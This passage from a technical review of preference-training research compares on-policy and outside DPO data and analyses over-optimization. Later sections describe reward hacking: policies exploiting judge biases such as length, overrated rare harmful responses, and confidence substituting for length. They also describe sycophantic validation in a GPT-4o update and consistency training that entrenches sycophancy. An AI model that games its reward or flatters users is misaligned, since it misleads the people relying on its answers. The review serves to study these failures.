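
Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, compared the two sources on two models with 8 billion parameters. One was the Llama 3.1 chat model, and the other was a checkpoint from the open Tülu 3 family that had supervised training but no preference training. The outside pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 prompts with responses from a pool of models. For the on-policy pairs, each model answered the same prompts before training began. The same reward model labelled both kinds of pair, and all training used DPO.

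Li and Khashabi then broke down the AlpacaEval results by topic. Training the Llama model on its own responses gave a higher length-adjusted win rate than training it on outside responses in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0 points). Outside responses did better in creative writing (by 2.9 points) and personal recommendations (by 3.3 points). The researchers conclude that on-policy data suit tasks with right and wrong answers, while outside data suit tasks where people can reasonably prefer different things. They found that response length did not explain the pattern. However, AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts across all topics, so a difference of three points on one topic could be due to chance.

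This pattern seems to conflict with Lanchantin and colleagues' results, in which online training helped far more in chat than in mathematics. But the responses in that experiment all came from the model being trained, and varied only in how recently the model had generated them. Li and Khashabi took all their on-policy responses from the starting model. A model's first attempts at creative writing may be poor training data even if its attempts later in training are useful.

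Across all topics, the two sources were almost tied, and an even mixture beat both. Every run used the same number of pairs. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates, including results with HelpSteer2, a second preference dataset.

| Starting model | Dataset | Before training | Outside only | Own only | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
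| Tülu 3 | HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 chat | UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 chat | HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The abstract of *SIMPLEMIX* reports an average improvement of 6.03 points over the single sources, but that figure matches only the Tülu model's results. The average for the Llama model is about 3.0 points. On eight other benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and common sense, the mixture beat the better single source by about 0.4 to 1.1 points.

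The mixture also beat HyPO, which trains on outside pairs and uses the model's own samples only for a KL penalty. With UltraFeedback, HyPO reached 18.1% on the Tülu model and 27.9% on the Llama model. Labelling some of the model's own samples therefore helped more than using them only to limit how far the policy moves.

Variety may explain the mixture's success, since a single model tends to give similar answers to the same prompt. Li and Khashabi tried to get more varied responses from the Llama model by raising the sampling temperature or by asking it for a different answer each time. This gave win rates of 21.4% to 26.9%, all below the mixture's 29.4%, and a reward model gave the more varied responses lower scores. So variety did not help when it lowered quality. Keeping only the best 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs, ranked by reward, improved the mixture further.

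When they varied the proportions, an even split did best for both models. They tested this on only one dataset, so other datasets may favour a different split, particularly if their outside responses are much better or worse. *InCo-DPO* (2025) also found that a combination beat either source alone. Training on the model's own responses always did better than training on outside ones, but the results with outside responses depended on which model wrote them. With UltraFeedback prompts, the score was 57.2 using responses from Athene-70B, 65.8 using Qwen2.5-72B's and 65.9 using Llama 3.3 70B's. On another set of prompts, training on the model's own responses scored only 0.3 points higher than training on Qwen2.5-72B's.

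### Which source to use first

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tested how the order of the two sources affects performance. They trained five models for two rounds of DPO. Each round used either outside pairs from UltraFeedback or pairs of fresh samples from the current policy. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates after each round.

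| Model | Start | Outside | Own | Outside, outside | Outside, own | Own, outside | Own, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B chat | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 27.8% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 44.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
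| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from outside ones, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from outside ones. Phi-2 and Qwen2.5 got slightly worse when trained on their own responses, and Pythia got slightly worse with either source.

After one round of training on outside pairs, a second round on Zephyr's own responses added 12.5 points, while a second round on more outside pairs added only 3.0. Zephyr did best with outside pairs first and its own responses second, scoring 14 points higher than with two rounds on its own responses.

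Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing preference training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model writes few good responses, so it needs diverse outside data to learn what the judge prefers. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model already writes good responses often enough to learn from them, and high-quality data help most.

To separate diversity and quality from the effect of using the model's own responses, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3. Like UltraFeedback's, these responses came from outside the model, but they were higher in quality and less diverse. In the first round, the Llama 3 pairs added 5.4 points, far less than UltraFeedback's 12.7. In the second round, after Zephyr had trained on UltraFeedback, the Llama 3 pairs added 8.6 points and UltraFeedback added 3.0.

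This evidence supports the two-stage account, with some caveats. Sun and colleagues measure diversity by the difference in log-probability between a pair's two responses, which reflects contrast within a pair more than variety across a dataset. The second UltraFeedback round also seems to have reused the first round's pairs, so repetition may explain part of its small gain. In the second round, Zephyr gained 4 points more from its own responses than from Llama 3's, although Llama 3 had the higher AlpacaEval score by then. Response quality alone would not explain this, so the match between the data and the policy probably matters too.

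Supervised training can also prepare a model for outside pairs. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment that used preference pairs other researchers had collected for a different model family to train a model that answers questions about images. DPO alone converged slowly. Supervised training on the chosen responses before DPO made those responses more likely under the policy and made the DPO updates steadier.

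### A test for when to switch

Sun and colleagues propose a test for deciding whether to train a model on its own responses or outside ones. For each prompt, the preference model compares each of two responses from the model with each of two outside responses. If the outside responses win most of these comparisons, the researchers recommend training on outside pairs. Otherwise, they recommend the model's own responses. With 2,000 prompts, the test requires 8,000 comparisons and uses about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training.

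Sun and colleagues derive the test from a measure of how closely each source matches an ideal distribution that ranks responses exactly as the preference model does. To make the calculation practical, they assume that each source always gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's. The measure then reduces to a win rate.

| Model | Own responses' win rate at the start | After a round on outside pairs | After a round on its own responses |
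|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B chat | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| Zephyr 7B | 40% | 66% | 58% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% | 47% | 38% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 22% | 26% | 24% |

(The paper prints the formula for this score the other way round, as the outside responses' share of wins, but that contradicts its own algorithm and its reading of the results.)

The test picked the better source for the next round in 14 of 15 cases, but a rule that gave Llama 3 its own responses and every other model outside ones would also have been right 14 times. Llama 3 had already been through preference training at Meta, and the other four models had not. Only Zephyr moved from one side of 50% to the other, so it is the only evidence for a switch within a single model.

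The test's one error came after Zephyr's first round of training on its own responses. PairRM preferred Zephyr's responses to the outside ones 58% of the time, but a stronger judge based on GPT-4 Turbo preferred them only 46% of the time. Outside pairs then helped more, as the test would have predicted with the stronger judge.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on three of the models with SLiC-HF, a loss that stops pushing two responses apart once the chosen one is more likely by a set margin. The results were broadly similar except for Llama 3. Its win rate reached 28.9% after a round on outside pairs, and the test indicated that it should train on its own responses next, but doing so cut the win rate to 12.7%. There was no such collapse with DPO. The researchers suggest that the difference between the losses is responsible, but they did not test this.

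Li and Khashabi's near-tie for Llama 3.1 is also hard to reconcile with the 6-point lead for own responses on Llama 3, since the models are closely related and both experiments used UltraFeedback prompts. But the experiments used different preference models and training settings, and either difference could change which source appears better.

### How much the quality of the chosen response matters

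A pair can also mix sources, with an outside response chosen and the model's own rejected. Whether this helps depends on what each response contributes, which Pan and colleagues studied by training the Tülu 3 checkpoint on pairs of controlled quality. They collected five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model.

Changing the chosen response affected the AlpacaEval win rate much more than changing the rejected response, even though the rejected responses varied over a wider range of reward scores (5.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the chosen responses). When the worst response was always rejected, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen response improved from second-worst to best. When the best response was always chosen, the win rate was 33.6% with the second-best response rejected and 36.5% with the worst rejected.

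Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Raising the quality of the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with identical chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

They conclude that the chosen responses set an upper limit on what DPO can achieve. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) provides strong evidence against a strict limit by training the same Tülu 3 checkpoint on pairs from two weak models, one somewhat better than the other. When the chosen responses came from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that scored 11.4 points below the checkpoint on average, the checkpoint still improved by 2.1 points. When they came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the checkpoint ended up 0.4 points better than when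 trained on Tülu 3's own preference data, which relied on much stronger models.

This is possible because DPO follows the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions, as in Pan and colleagues' formula, rather than simply copying the chosen responses. If the better of two weak models makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, the ratio is higher for careful arithmetic, and training can make a policy more careful even if it is already more careful than either model.

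However, pairing a stronger outside model's responses with a weaker one's does not always improve the model being trained. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested pairs from Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Across six settings, the average benchmark score changed by between -3.0 and +1.6 points. Such pairs can also pass on unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that pairs of strong and weak models' responses can make a model more inclined to agree with users, even when the data have nothing to do with agreement.

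### What self-generated rejected responses add

Pan and colleagues also analyse a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses come from a fixed outside source $\pi_c$ and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the policy. When $\beta$ is small, DPO gives every pair a weight of about one half, so the gradient is roughly

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\approx-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_c}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]\Big)$$

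The second expectation is zero because it equals the gradient of the sum of all the policy's probabilities, which is always 1. The first expectation is the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses. A more precise calculation adds a small KL penalty, but the rejected responses otherwise make no difference on average.

This is less surprising given that supervised training also lowers the probability of responses absent from its data. Suppose a policy stored as a lookup table of response scores produces a failure with probability $p$, and that failure never appears among the chosen responses. Supervised training lowers the failure's score in proportion to $p$, because raising the probability of other responses leaves less for this one. Online DPO with random rejected samples lowers the score when it samples and rejects the failure, which also happens with probability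 $p$.

The result depends on the rejected response being a random sample. If a judge instead rejects the worst of eight samples, and the failure is always the worst, training pushes against a rare failure about eight times as strongly. But a one-in-a-million failure would still be the rejected response in only about eight of every million pairs.

Even random samples from the policy have one advantage over outside rejected responses, because they contain the policy's own faults at the rates it produces them. Suppose the policy insults the tourist in Paris 10% of the time, while an outside source of rejected responses does so only 1% of the time. With $\beta=1$, Pan and colleagues' formula gives the following results.

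| | Notre-Dame | Countryside | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Source of chosen responses | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Outside source of rejected responses | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Policy after training with outside rejected responses | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| Policy after training with its own rejected responses | 90% | 9% | 1% |

Training on the outside responses barely reduces the insults, because insults are equally common among the chosen and rejected responses. When the rejected responses come from the policy itself, the policy ends up matching the source of the chosen responses exactly, which is also the aim of supervised training.

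Pan and colleagues tested the predicted similarity between online DPO and supervised training on the Tülu checkpoint. When the chosen responses were UltraFeedback's best, online DPO reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 37.6% and supervised training reached 35.8%. With a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. The two methods differed by less than a point on the other four benchmarks.

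Rejected responses can help when a judge has picked them for being bad. Pan and colleagues' offline run, which paired the same best responses with the worst outside ones, scored 77.4% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 62.2% on TruthfulQA, compared with 74.5% and 58.0% for online DPO with random self-generated rejections. The offline run also did better on MMLU and grade-school mathematics, and did worse only on AlpacaEval. In the *CroCo* experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that DPO on another model's pairs beat supervised training on that model's responses.

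None of these experiments varied the source of the rejected responses while keeping their quality the same, so they do not isolate the value of a model's own mistakes. They also measured average performance, which gives little information about rare failures.

Pairing outside chosen responses with the model's own rejected ones can work less well than using the model's responses for both. *3D-Properties* (2024) tested this on MATH competition problems, using the dataset's reference solutions as the outside chosen responses. In all four comparisons, accuracy was 3.2 to 4.3 points lower than with fully self-generated pairs. A reference solution differs from the model's attempt in style as well as correctness, so the model may learn to imitate the style instead of fixing the mistake.

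Pan and colleagues had more success with a small on-policy share. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the model wrote eight responses, and a reward model compared the best of them with the existing chosen response. The winner became the chosen response and the other the rejected one. With strong outside responses in the rest of the data, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share raised it to 39.2%. TruthfulQA scores fell by about 2 points.

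The paper reports a gain of about 2 points with weaker outside responses. But the baseline appears to be the run with second-worst chosen responses, while the mixtures used medium ones. Compared with the run that also used medium chosen responses, the gain is 1 point or less. The mixing procedure lets the model's best response replace the chosen one, so any gain may come as much from better chosen responses as from self-generated rejected ones.

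### What developers report doing

The share of on-policy data in published recipes ranges from almost none to all of it. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, labels 19,444 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 271,409 preference pairs (7.2%) as on-policy, and 5.8% of the 70-billion-parameter model's. Even in those pairs, the model wrote only one of the two responses. Ai2 gives less detail about the sources of the other subsets, so the true share could be higher.

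Ai2 also ran an ablation, which changes one part of a recipe to measure its effect. It used the same prompts to compare pairs written entirely by other models, pairs in which the Tülu checkpoint wrote one response, and a combination of the two. Including the model's own responses improved average performance. This result is better evidence than the recipe itself, but it covers only one model and does not test fully self-generated pairs.

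Meta relied much more on recent data in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It ran six rounds of post-training and collected new human preference labels in each. The reward model was trained on all the labels collected so far, but DPO used only the latest batches. Human annotators also improved some of the chosen responses by editing them, so those pairs no longer came entirely from the model. Meta discarded pairs in which the two responses were of similar quality.

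Ai2's later report, *Olmo 3* (2025), places more emphasis on the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses. The team first used better models to write the responses in its older preference data, but this brought no benefit, probably because the rejected responses improved along with the chosen ones. When the team selected pairs with a larger difference in quality, the new data clearly beat the old. Adding pairs from a strong and a weak outside model improved results further, because the two kinds of data helped on different tasks.

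Recipes from 2026 still differ widely. *OffSeeker* (2026), a report on an AI agent for web research, describes about 21,000 preference pairs that all came from the agent's own supervised checkpoint. For each task, the developers paired the agent's two best attempts with its two worst. They sampled the attempts before preference training because online reinforcement learning was too expensive.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO using only outside responses, with each pair contrasting a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At first, this training made the model less accurate. The same recipe worked on a model with a more conventional architecture, which suggests that the outside data wasn't the problem. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and training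 normally includes a mechanism that balances the load between them. Once the developers turned off this mechanism during DPO, training improved the responses without harming reasoning.

That episode shows why a recipe is weak evidence about cause, since a developer changes many things at once and usually publishes only the final version. Training settings alone can affect scores more than the source of the data does. In one set of Tülu 3 tests, all with UltraFeedback, the average score ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on the settings for a single variant of DPO. Training time also influences the choice of method. Ai2 used DPO for most of its experiments because PPO, which trains on fresh samples, scored about the same or slightly lower without much tuning and took 28 hours on two machines instead of 4 hours on one.

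Even less is known about the most capable models, since their developers rarely publish such details. Lambert writes that the need for on-policy preference data is "not well documented", and that the balance between human and AI-labelled data in the latest models is unknown.

The table below lists the conditions under which each source did best. Margins are in AlpacaEval points unless the table says otherwise.

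| Condition | What did best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding prompts | The model's own responses | Ahead of outside ones by 5.7 and 7.0 points (Li and Khashabi) |
| Creative writing and recommendations | Outside responses | Ahead of the model's own by 2.9 and 3.3 points (Li and Khashabi) |
| General chat, with the same number of pairs | An even mixture | Ahead of the better single source by 1.5 to 5.9 points (Li and Khashabi) |
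| The judge prefers the model's responses to outside ones (Llama 3) | The model's own responses | First-round gain of 9.5 points, against 3.1 (Sun and colleagues) |
| The judge prefers outside responses (Zephyr at the start) | Outside responses | First-round gain of 12.7 points, against 5.6 (Sun and colleagues) |
| Zephyr after a round on outside pairs | The model's own responses | Second-round gain of 12.5 points, against 3.0 (Sun and colleagues) |
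| Strong outside chosen responses already available | Outside pairs with a 10% or 20% on-policy share | Ahead of outside pairs alone by 4.9 and 4.7 points (Pan and colleagues) |
| Competition mathematics, with reference solutions available | The model's own responses on both sides of the pair | Accuracy 3.2 to 4.3 points higher than with reference solutions as the chosen responses (*3D-Properties*) |
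| Two weak outside models of clearly different quality | Outside pairs, about level with Tülu 3's mixture | Benchmark average 0.4 points higher (*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*) |

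## How flawed labels are exploited

All preference training relies on a labeller, and most labellers make some systematic mistakes. A policy that learns to exploit these mistakes can score well without doing what people want, which is called reward hacking. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes the resulting over-optimization from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimized model also improves on new examples, but by a measure that no longer tracks real quality.

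Lambert cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Preference data can reinforce this kind of validation if labellers give too much weight to support and too little to accuracy.

### A judge that likes long answers

Suppose a judge scores answers for accuracy but also adds a point for every 50 words, while readers would subtract one. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt. The answer the judge scores highest becomes the chosen response, and the one it scores lowest becomes the rejected response.

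Length and accuracy are independent and normally distributed. The standard deviation of length stays at 50 words, while that of accuracy falls from 5 points to 2 and then to 0.5, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and so its accuracy varies less. Among eight such answers, the judge's highest and lowest scores are on average 2.85 standard deviations apart. We assume each round of training moves the policy's average length and accuracy by half the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

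| Round | Variance in judge's scores due to length | Change in accuracy | Change in length | Change in judge's score | Change in readers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | +7.0 | +14 words | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| 2 | 20% | +2.5 | +32 words | +3.2 | +1.9 |
| 3 | 80% | +0.3 | +64 words | +1.6 | −1.0 |

The judge's length bias is equally strong in every round. It hardly matters in the first round, because the answers differ so much in accuracy. By the third round, nearly all the answers are accurate, so length decides most of the verdicts and the answers start to get worse for readers. The judge's score still rises in every round, so a developer who watched only that score would think all three rounds had succeeded.

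### What a labeller can see in fresh samples

If a labeller who shares the readers' taste judges the third round's samples instead, the same calculation shows training shortening the answers by 64 words and raising the readers' score by 1.6. Fresh samples help here because they contain the habit that the policy has just picked up, so this labeller can reject it. The original judge would label that habit as good, and the fresh samples would give the policy more examples of it to learn from.

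Once the policy samples a rare exploit that the labeller mistakes for good work, training makes the exploit spread faster and faster, as it would a rare good response.

Even a perfect labeller can't prefer a response without an exploit unless the policy produces one. If 99.9% of a policy's responses share an exploit, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a response without it. In the other groups, the labeller can only choose between responses that use the exploit. An exploit is therefore much easier to correct before it becomes this common.

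Offline DPO fails differently. If the developer kept training on the first round's pairs, length would still account for only 4% of the variance in the judge's scores, and more passes would repeat the judge's mistakes without adding new ones. When the two responses in a pair come from different writers, the policy can also learn the shortcut of telling the writers apart. But no one labels the responses that the offline policy moves towards, so even a labeller who would spot the problem immediately never sees it.

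*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) shows how contradictory labels can make this worse. Suppose one label ranks answer A above answer B, and another ranks B above A. The DPO loss is then equally low for a policy that splits evenly between A and B and for one that nearly always gives a third answer that isn't in the training data.

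### Low training error does not guarantee low regret

A natural defence is to make the reward model very accurate before optimizing a policy against it. Lukas Fluri and five co-authors examined this in a 2025 paper, which Fluri summarizes in a post on the forum LessWrong. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with low average error on it leads to a low-regret policy.

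Any distribution that includes every possible response is safe if the error is small enough, but the permitted error is proportional to the probability of the rarest response. For 53-token responses, that probability is at most $10^{-249}$, so the guarantee would require an average error below $10^{-249}$ of the reward's range.

At any realistic error level, a reward model can enormously overrate a bad response that is rare in the data without raising its average error much. A policy that maximizes the learned reward then gives that response. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalize harmful answers but has seen hardly any with a cat emoji in place of every space. There are too many such styles for any dataset to cover them all well.

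Even with a KL penalty, a policy can exploit a reward model's errors. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response once in a million times, and that response's true reward is 1 point below that of the usual response. If the reward model overrates the harmful response by 2.4 points and $\beta=0.1$, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives it about half the time. Yet this mistake adds only 2.4 millionths of a point to the reward model's average error on the reference policy's samples.

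The mathematics is sound, but each premise is open to question when applied to real training:

- **The reward model makes the worst possible mistake.** The theorem shows that a harmful reward model with low error exists, and says nothing about how often training produces one. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning usually does better than the worst case.
- **The policy finds the mistake.** The proof assumes perfect optimization. A policy that learns from a few samples per prompt will probably never try a one-in-a-million response, although an attacker might find a prompt that makes it common.
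- **The data stay fixed.** If people label new samples as the policy changes, an exploit enters the data once it becomes common. This helps only if the labeller recognizes it.
- **The labels reflect the true reward.** The theorem grants the reward model a low error against what people really want. A biased judge breaks this premise in the unhelpful direction, because a model can match the judge's labels perfectly and still be wrong.

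The argument therefore shows that low error does not prove safety, but it gives no estimate of how often preference training goes wrong. Limited data can cause problems even when the labeller is unbiased. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows for a lookup table that the standard way of fitting a reward converges to the truth with unlimited data but leads to over-optimization with a limited amount.

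### How far a fixed judge can take a policy

Measuring over-optimization with human labels is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the design that most later studies use, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human labellers. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

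The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The first is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, so a developer has more room for error.

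Larger proxies and more labels raised the peak, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues also tested stronger KL penalties. A penalty worked like early stopping, in that training settled sooner but the gold score at any given KL divergence was no better than without one. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings, and Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimization at a given KL divergence. Either way, a developer needs some measure of true quality, which the proxy cannot supply, to know where to stop.

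#### The same curve under DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses at seven KL settings each. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

With a weak KL constraint, the models typically did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to over-optimize almost at once, while the largest declined little or not at all when trained with IPO. Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted which models of a given size wrote better summaries, so a developer cannot use them to decide when to stop training.

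The models exploited length, among other features, and smaller models relied on it more. A length penalty changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but the over-optimization remained and may have worsened.

#### How much more labels help

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

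$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}$$

The theory treats optimization as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The expected best of $m$ draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\ln m}$, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses. The KL budget imposes a similar limit, because a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot be very selective.

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the peak gold score of best-of-$n$ sampling, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The fits of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ and $\ln M$ did not differ significantly at that size. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted slightly but significantly better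 than $\ln M$ when the labels had no noise.

Taken literally, the formula implies that collecting more labels helps only a little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 40%, and ten times as many labels make only 2.3 more units of KL divergence worthwhile. But all the comparisons came from one fixed reference policy, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. They also used the gold score to find each peak, which a developer with only a proxy could not do.

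### Refreshing the labels

Gao and colleagues predicted that collecting new labels and retraining the reward model $k$ times during optimization would increase the final gold score by $b\,d\ln k$, if the constants stayed the same each time. The second round would add $0.69\,b\,d$ and the fourth only $0.29\,b\,d$.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. They then trained a new proxy reward model with 70 million parameters and optimized the policy against it with PPO. They repeated most settings eight times.

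After one round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds it stayed positive, as long as the policy restarted from its original weights each round. This held even when the proxy learned only from the latest 1,000 pairs, so the benefit came from newer responses as well as extra data. Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked best. The gains shrank after the third round, in line with the logarithmic prediction, and some over-optimization remained.

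Restarting the policy mattered a great deal. When each round continued from the previous policy, as iterative DPO commonly does, the average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. New labels help little if the policy no longer writes better responses to choose from. Starting partway between the old and new weights improved the policy steadily but did not match a full restart.

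They also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had proposed ensembles for a single round of training. With the smallest proxies, averaging the scores was no better than using the latest model alone. With proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results from pooled data by the fourth round. An ensemble can cancel mistakes that its members make independently, but not a bias they all share, such as the preference for long answers in the length example.

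The gold labels in these experiments were correct by definition, so the experiments show the benefit of refreshing labels when the labeller can detect the flaw. There is less evidence about training for many rounds with a fixed judge. Tang and colleagues' win rates rose and fell under a fixed proxy, but Kim and colleagues' policy kept improving through three rounds with one reward model. A fixed judge may be good enough for a short run, but neither result shows how many rounds are safe.

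### When correcting one bias creates another

A developer who knows that a judge overrates length can correct for it by subtracting points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested this correction by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model with GRPO against a fixed reward model. It compared no length penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong one, with four runs of each.

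| | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy changed, so training against the reward model alone did not cause these changes.

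Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to score well had moved from making answers longer to making them more confident. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so under a length penalty a model that stops hedging tends to gain on both counts. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact, which could explain part of the lost accuracy.

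A standard check on the corrected reward model could miss this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a real correction from a substitution, even if the score is computed using the true reward. The same corrected reward can help one starting policy and harm another, because the two policies move towards different responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend sampling from a policy trained on the corrected reward and checking at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of its responses. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a substitution.

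### Models that label their own outputs

A model can also judge its own outputs. This is inexpensive, but the model may approve of the errors it tends to make. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied a broad family of such methods, which train a model to agree with itself across different samples or versions of a prompt. They trained 108 open models to misbehave, then tested seven methods on them in 602 runs.

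Reward hacking decreased in 63% of runs, broad misbehaviour learned from narrow training data in 72%, and sycophancy in only 25%. Reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews decreased in 50%, as expected by chance. Africa and Mani suggest that these methods suppress erratic faults and reinforce consistent ones. Their reward-hacking models exploited tests in many different ways, while their sycophantic models agreed and gave praise in much the same way each time.

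They also prove that keeping a model's top-scoring sample makes misalignment more common if higher-scoring samples are more likely to be misaligned, and that choosing from more samples makes it worse. If higher-scoring samples are less likely to be misaligned, selection reduces misalignment. In the experiments, however, the scores were usually almost unrelated to misalignment, so selection could not explain most of the changes.

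In a control experiment that trained models on a single answer of their own to each prompt, with no scoring or selection, reward hacking fell by 7.1 percentage points and sycophancy barely changed. Africa and Mani infer that training on self-generated text weakens erratic faults, while scoring and selection strengthen sycophancy. The second inference is less certain, since they report a statistically significant difference from the control for only one method. Sycophancy also increased when an outside reward model picked the responses, so the problem is not unique to self-labelling.

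The study provides limited evidence about preference pairs for two reasons. In its self-rewarding method, the model grades one answer from 0 to 5 and is then fine-tuned on that answer with the grade attached, so the training never contrasts a chosen response with a rejected one. The increase in sycophancy was also concentrated in base models. It averaged 19.8 percentage points in Llama base models and was close to zero in their instruction-tuned versions, which had already been through preference training. A separate score for compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113.

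### When the reward favours misbehaviour

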